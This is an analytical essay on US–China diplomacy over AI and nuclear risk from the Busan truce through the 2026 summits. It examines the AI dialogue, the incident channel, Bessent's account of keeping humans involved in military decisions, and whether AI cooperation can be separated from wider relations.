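AI diplomacy does not seem to have improved with general relations after the truce in Busan. The two governments still would not support the text the Assembly voted on a month after the truce, or the one at the summit in A Coruña three months after it. The American committee vote the day after the truce is not evidence either way, because the delegation must have settled its position beforehand. Over the same year, Washington restricted a chip in April, agreed to release it in July and offered a better one in December. American chip policy was clearly open to bargaining with Beijing, while the two governments' positions on human control hardly changed.

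That stability is weak evidence that cooperation can be separated from the wider relationship. It shows that warmer relations did not produce new commitments, but not that cooperation can continue when relations are bad. The AI talks that began in Geneva in May 2024 could have provided evidence of that. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but Biden left office before one took place. They do not appear to have held one in 2025 either, although China's account of the Busan meeting listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate.

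It is hard to know why the talks stalled. They had stalled before the trade war began, so the trade war is at most a partial explanation. Two other possible reasons are that the first round ended in complaints about export controls and that the new administration disliked international rules on AI.

### Broken, lapsed or never tested

Neither government has openly automated its launch decision or denied that people should control it, although outsiders could not detect a secret breach. The defence act and the joint statement at the UN at least make a secret American reversal less likely. China published nothing comparable at the UN about its own system in these months, judging by its votes and accounts of them.

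By early 2026 the joint work on nuclear risk and AI safety that Sullivan had hoped for had lapsed, or had never really started. Neither president had promised further steps, so the lack of follow-up did not breach the pledge. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, an Indian analysis from April 2026, still named rivalry and uneven commitments as the main limits on what the UN resolution could achieve. AI safety returned to the leaders' agenda in May 2026.

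The pledge itself was never tested. The trade war's high tariffs and chip controls gave neither government a reason to automate a nuclear launch. An American arms sale to Taiwan could have tested whether China would continue talks on AI risk, but apparently no such talks were under way when the United States announced one of the largest ever packages for the island in December 2025. China responded with sanctions on American defence companies and large military exercises.

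## The Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington on 24 September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. Over those six months their governments agreed to resume talks on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action that uses AI. This is much closer to the Lima statement than the earlier agreements were. The Chinese government does not appear to have confirmed it.

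### Beijing, May

Observers speculated for months before Trump's state visit about deals on chips, supply chains and AI safety, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists. China's published comments on AI after the visit were brief. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said in answer to a question on 19 May that the leaders had had "constructive exchanges" on AI and had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. In Xinhua's account, he gave no date, agenda or list of participants and did not mention nuclear weapons or human control.

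Biden and Xi had agreed on the same thing at Woodside in 2023, which led to a single meeting in Geneva. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the Chinese side as treating the talks as a "cooperation pillar" of the relationship, similar to past climate dialogues. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

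This difference matters for separability. A government that uses AI talks to steady a relationship has a reason to start them when it wants better relations and to suspend them to show displeasure, while one that uses them to manage risk has most reason to keep talking when relations are bad.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists questions the new dialogue would have to settle, including who should attend, how to treat open-source models, whether China gets access to American models, and how the talks relate to chip export controls. Discussion of those controls had already taken up much of the Geneva meeting.

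In July, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump. Officials would discuss the risks of increasingly powerful models and the tensions caused by the race to build them.

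According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. This is partly commentary for a home audience, but it suggests that the politics of such talks had changed in China. By Sullivan's account, Chinese officials in 2024 suspected that American proposals on AI risk were a trap. In 2026 commentators could present an American request for talks as a sign of Chinese strength, which made it easier to accept.

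### Washington, September

The American and Chinese governments each published a list of results from Xi's visit of 23 to 25 September. The White House published the American list as a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes at length. Xinhua published the Chinese list as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two lists nearly match on AI.

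| Subject | American wording | Chinese wording |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

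Officials had presumably agreed on this passage in advance, as they seem to have done in Lima. Both governments are on record with almost the same words, so the evidence for the dialogue and the channel is stronger than for anything the leaders said about AI in Shenzhen.

Both lists refer to the "next" exchange, which implies that officials had already held one. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent had focused on the channel when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Yonhap took the November date to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. China's readout of that meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue, though officials could have held one separately.

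The Chinese list mentions nuclear weapons only in connection with Iran. The item most relevant to a nuclear crisis, which comes after the eight numbered points, is an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". If a warning system falsely reported an attack, officers on both sides would need to reach each other within minutes, and a memorandum could settle in advance who calls whom. But the militaries had agreed only to finish the document, and a line between them helps only if the side being called answers. In August 2022 China cancelled several of its regular military talks with the United States.

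### What the incident channel could do

Berkowitz reports that some people compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but he points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to use it or what each side would have to tell the other. In their 1971 accidents agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union at least listed the events that required a message, and they later added code words. The AI channel could develop similarly. It is the first measure since Lima that could give officials in both countries regular work on AI risk.

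How useful it would be depends on the incident. If an AI system running on computers in one country attacked networks in the other, the first government might call to say that it did not order the attack. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same, so the denial alone would prove nothing. The caller would have to add something the other side could check, such as which model was involved or how to block it.

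An admission is easier to believe because it embarrasses the government making it. A government has little reason to invent a report that someone has stolen a dangerous model from one of its companies, but the embarrassment might also keep it from calling at all. A fault in a nuclear warning system would be even more awkward to report, because it would reveal a weakness in the caller's defences. The governments have not said whether such a fault would count as an AI incident, and they may prefer to leave it to the military line.

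### An agreed name that only one side uses

The White House said that the two leaders had also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". When a reporter asked about the term on 26 September, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China takes the American position seriously and "respects" the American wording (尊重美方的提法), according to Zhao (2026), in *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问*. The ministry did not say that China would adopt the term, and China's own list of results used "AI" throughout.

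This is a small matter, but it shows how an American account of an agreement with China can go further than the Chinese one, even when both governments publish something within a day. It could also cause confusion, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, while the Trump administration uses it for AI in general. Under the researchers' definition, the term "SI incident" would exclude incidents involving nearly all the software that a military might put into a warning system.

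Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's steps were important because they created working groups that might keep disputes from escalating, though CBS saw no major breakthrough. As part of the same package, China and the United States endorsed tariff reductions on $30 billion of goods, praised their cooperation against illegal drugs and welcomed two giant pandas to Atlanta.

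Two days later, Guo said China was willing to continue exchanges with Washington through the AI dialogue and similar frameworks, according to Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). He described this as part of building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", the phrase both governments had adopted for their relationship as a whole.

### Shenzhen, 19 November

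On 16 November, three days before the leaders met again, Washington announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips from Nvidia and other American companies. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned amid spying allegations. Trump and Xi were still friendly in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes hand-holding, a brief hug and an hour-long meeting. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012.

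China's readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), has one sentence about AI safety. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (始终处于人类控制之下). His remarks on AI come in a list of his own proposals, after Taiwan, trade and drugs. The points that both sides agreed on come later and do not include AI. They agreed that the meeting had been constructive and that they would draw up an "action plan" for the relationship. The readout does not mention military AI or nuclear weapons.

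The Chinese reporters also attributed different terms to the two leaders. In their account, Xi talks about "artificial intelligence" (人工智能), while Trump wants more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能). Beijing was respecting the American wording by attributing it to Trump.

Trump gave NBC his own account of the talks. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he said that he and Xi had talked about super intelligence and thought it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not got into what "minimum" meant. BigGo is a news aggregator, and the quotations may have been translated into another language and back, so their exact wording deserves little weight. It is clear enough, though, that the presidents shared an interest in some kind of safeguard and did not specify one.

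On the same day, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented this as a contrast between the two leaders. Trump's two remarks are compatible if the two governments set only a few guardrails between themselves. That would fit the administration's 2025 position at the UN.

In a separate meeting in Shenzhen that day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a "Declaration toward Peace" that repeated the 1985 sentence about nuclear war. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply.

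In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) says the text belongs in the trash. He lists its main subjects as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war. Neither he nor Reuters reports anything in it about AI or human control of launch decisions. The three leaders had an obvious opportunity to repeat the Lima sentence and, with Putin there, to obtain a similar promise from Russia. They apparently chose the older and even less demanding sentence instead. Russia's past opposition to human control language may explain this, as may Trump's likely reluctance to repeat something Biden had negotiated.

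### Bessent's account

The most specific claim about Shenzhen comes from an interview that Bessent gave to CNBC on 20 November, after returning from the meeting. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the understanding, and they do not mean the same thing:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that the technology makes.
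- The technology "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. Taken literally, the first would rule out an air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles by itself and a drone that picks its own target. The second and third would probably allow both, because neither action is "major" on its own. All three would rule out a nuclear launch without any human involvement. Bessent did not name nuclear weapons in the remarks Reuters quotes, so the understanding covers them only by implication.

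"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". A commander who approves a list of a thousand targets without reading it is involved. So, arguably, is a leader who switches on an automatic retaliation system and then has no part in the launch.

Bessent is a cabinet member and had worked on the AI channel himself, so he was in a good position to know what the presidents had discussed. He also had a reason to make the understanding sound impressive, because Trump's party had just lost the midterm elections and he was presenting it as one of the main achievements of the trip. His account is more definite than Trump's. If the presidents did not discuss what their guardrails meant, it is a little odd that they settled a rule for major military operations. Perhaps they thought human involvement was too obvious to need defining, or perhaps Bessent turned a general exchange into an agreement.

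China has not clearly confirmed Bessent's account. Xi's remark about keeping AI under human control is consistent with it, and is broader in that he did not limit it to military uses. But the remark was his own proposal, and he did not mention armed forces.

The omission from the Chinese readout is weak evidence that Bessent was wrong. After Lima, the foreign ministry included the sentence on military AI only in its second, fuller account. After Shenzhen, China does not seem to have published a fuller account, nor the White House a fact sheet like the one in September. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Most likely, the leaders said something along these lines but never put it in writing.

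### Compared with Lima

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026, according to Bessent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Military decisions that involve AI, or only major ones |
| Nuclear weapons named? | Yes | No |
| What humans do | "Control" the decision | Are "involved" |
| Where the words come from | Readouts by both governments | A television interview |
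| Chinese version | The same commitment, published within hours | A general remark by Xi on AI and human control |
| Definition or means of checking | None | None |

The Shenzhen understanding covers a broader subject than the Lima statement. In 2024 Biden and Xi asked only for prudence in military AI outside nuclear weapons, and an understanding that covers all major operations would go well beyond that. But the Shenzhen understanding is less precise and less formal. The Lima statement can be quoted from a Chinese government website, while anyone who wants to hold China to the Shenzhen understanding would have to quote an American Treasury Secretary, and Beijing could answer that it never agreed to his wording.

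The first of Bessent's three versions would also require both governments to give up more. Neither seems to want a machine to launch its nuclear weapons, but both have reasons to want weapons that react faster than a person can. If Washington and Beijing required a human in every military decision, they would give up that speed, and their agreement would be much stronger evidence of separability than Lima was. If they meant only the decision to start a major operation, they gave up about as little as they did in 2024. The sceptical reading fits the second and third versions well. These are also more plausible, because it is hard to imagine two presidents banning automatic air defence in a one-hour meeting without announcing it.

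### "Nothing to do with competition"

Bessent argued in the same interview that rivalry over AI would not affect the understanding. He said a rule requiring human involvement before a major operation begins had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American labs had to keep their technological lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He said Trump had taken a "very firm line" on chips. Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, the H200, remained the most advanced one that China could buy with a licence.

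The two aims are compatible if the rule is narrow. A president can insist on deciding personally whether to start a war and still want better models and more chips than the other side. Bessent and Sullivan defended the same arrangement in similar terms, though their administrations agree on little else. Sullivan wanted to compete hard while managing the most dangerous risks.

Bessent's claim fails if the rule is broad. In air defence, drone warfare or cyber operations, waiting for a person to decide makes a military slower than an automated opponent. A commander who expects the other side to cheat would want to cheat too, which recreates the prisoner's dilemma. So the claim is true to the extent that the understanding does not restrain either military.

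The chip restrictions of 16 November are a better test of separability than Bessent's statements. China had suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, and it could have answered the new restrictions by cancelling the meeting or refusing to discuss AI. Xi did neither, and three days later he called for more coordination on AI safety, which is the kind of behaviour the hopeful reading predicts.

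But the restrictions may not have hurt China much. Bessent said that China had placed few orders even for the H200 while trying to build its own chip industry. If so, tighter limits on more advanced chips would hurt China less than similar limits did in 2022 or 2024. Chinese commentators had been expecting more controls since the summer, and according to Asia Times they thought that new ones would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Xi was also hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that week and had good reasons to avoid a public quarrel with his most important guest. For these reasons, the restrictions were not a very demanding test.

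### Separability or a warmer relationship

The two governments' steps on AI in 2026 came during the best period in US–China relations for years. One explanation is that they can now handle AI risk separately from their disputes. Another is that they had fewer disputes, or were hiding them better, and AI was one of many subjects on which they could be friendly. Both explanations predict what happened in 2026.

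Some invented numbers show how little the year can settle. Suppose that, in relations this warm, two governments that can separate AI risk from other disputes would set up a dialogue and an incident channel with a probability of 0.9. Suppose that two governments that link everything would do so with a probability of 0.8, because there is nothing unpleasant to link it to. An observer who starts at even odds should then move to

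(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

If the same steps had come during a trade war, with probabilities of perhaps 0.6 and 0.1, the observer's estimate would have moved to about 0.86.

The order of events also does little to show whether warmer relations brought the AI talks back. Trump and Xi agreed on their trade truce in October 2025, but AI talks did not resume until May 2026. The delay could support separability, since the talks should have resumed that winter if good relations were enough. But the talks may have waited because the truce was new and fragile and governments need a summit at which to announce things. The influence may also have run in the other direction, since Beijing described the AI dialogue as a way to improve the relationship.

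A third possibility is that the technology drove the change. By July the reported reason for holding talks was the increasing power of the leading models, which would have been worrying whether relations were good or bad. If fear of the models brought the two governments together, the talks could be truly separable from the wider relationship, because the fear would persist through a quarrel. But the fear could also have helped improve relations more widely, so an observer would still see the talks and the improvement happening together.

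The Chinese government's description favours the second explanation, at least for Beijing. Guo described the AI dialogue as part of the "strategic stability" relationship, and Xi raised human control of AI in a list that included Taiwan, on which he wanted the United States to "do the right thing" to avoid serious trouble. This does not prove that China would end the AI talks over Taiwan, since diplomats describe almost everything as part of the wider relationship, and Chinese officials might keep a useful channel open whatever they had said.

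Outside analysts mostly expected more friction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that both sides might want to build trust by starting with something easy. This resembles Sullivan's argument for Lima, except that Chen put AI among the hard subjects. The analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought that new chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington would test what they called a fragile détente.

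If they are right, evidence that was unavailable in 2026 may arrive soon. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, although both leaders said in Shenzhen that they wanted to maintain it. If an AI dialogue kept meeting after the truce collapsed, or officials used an incident channel during a dispute over Taiwan, it would be hard to attribute that to good relations.
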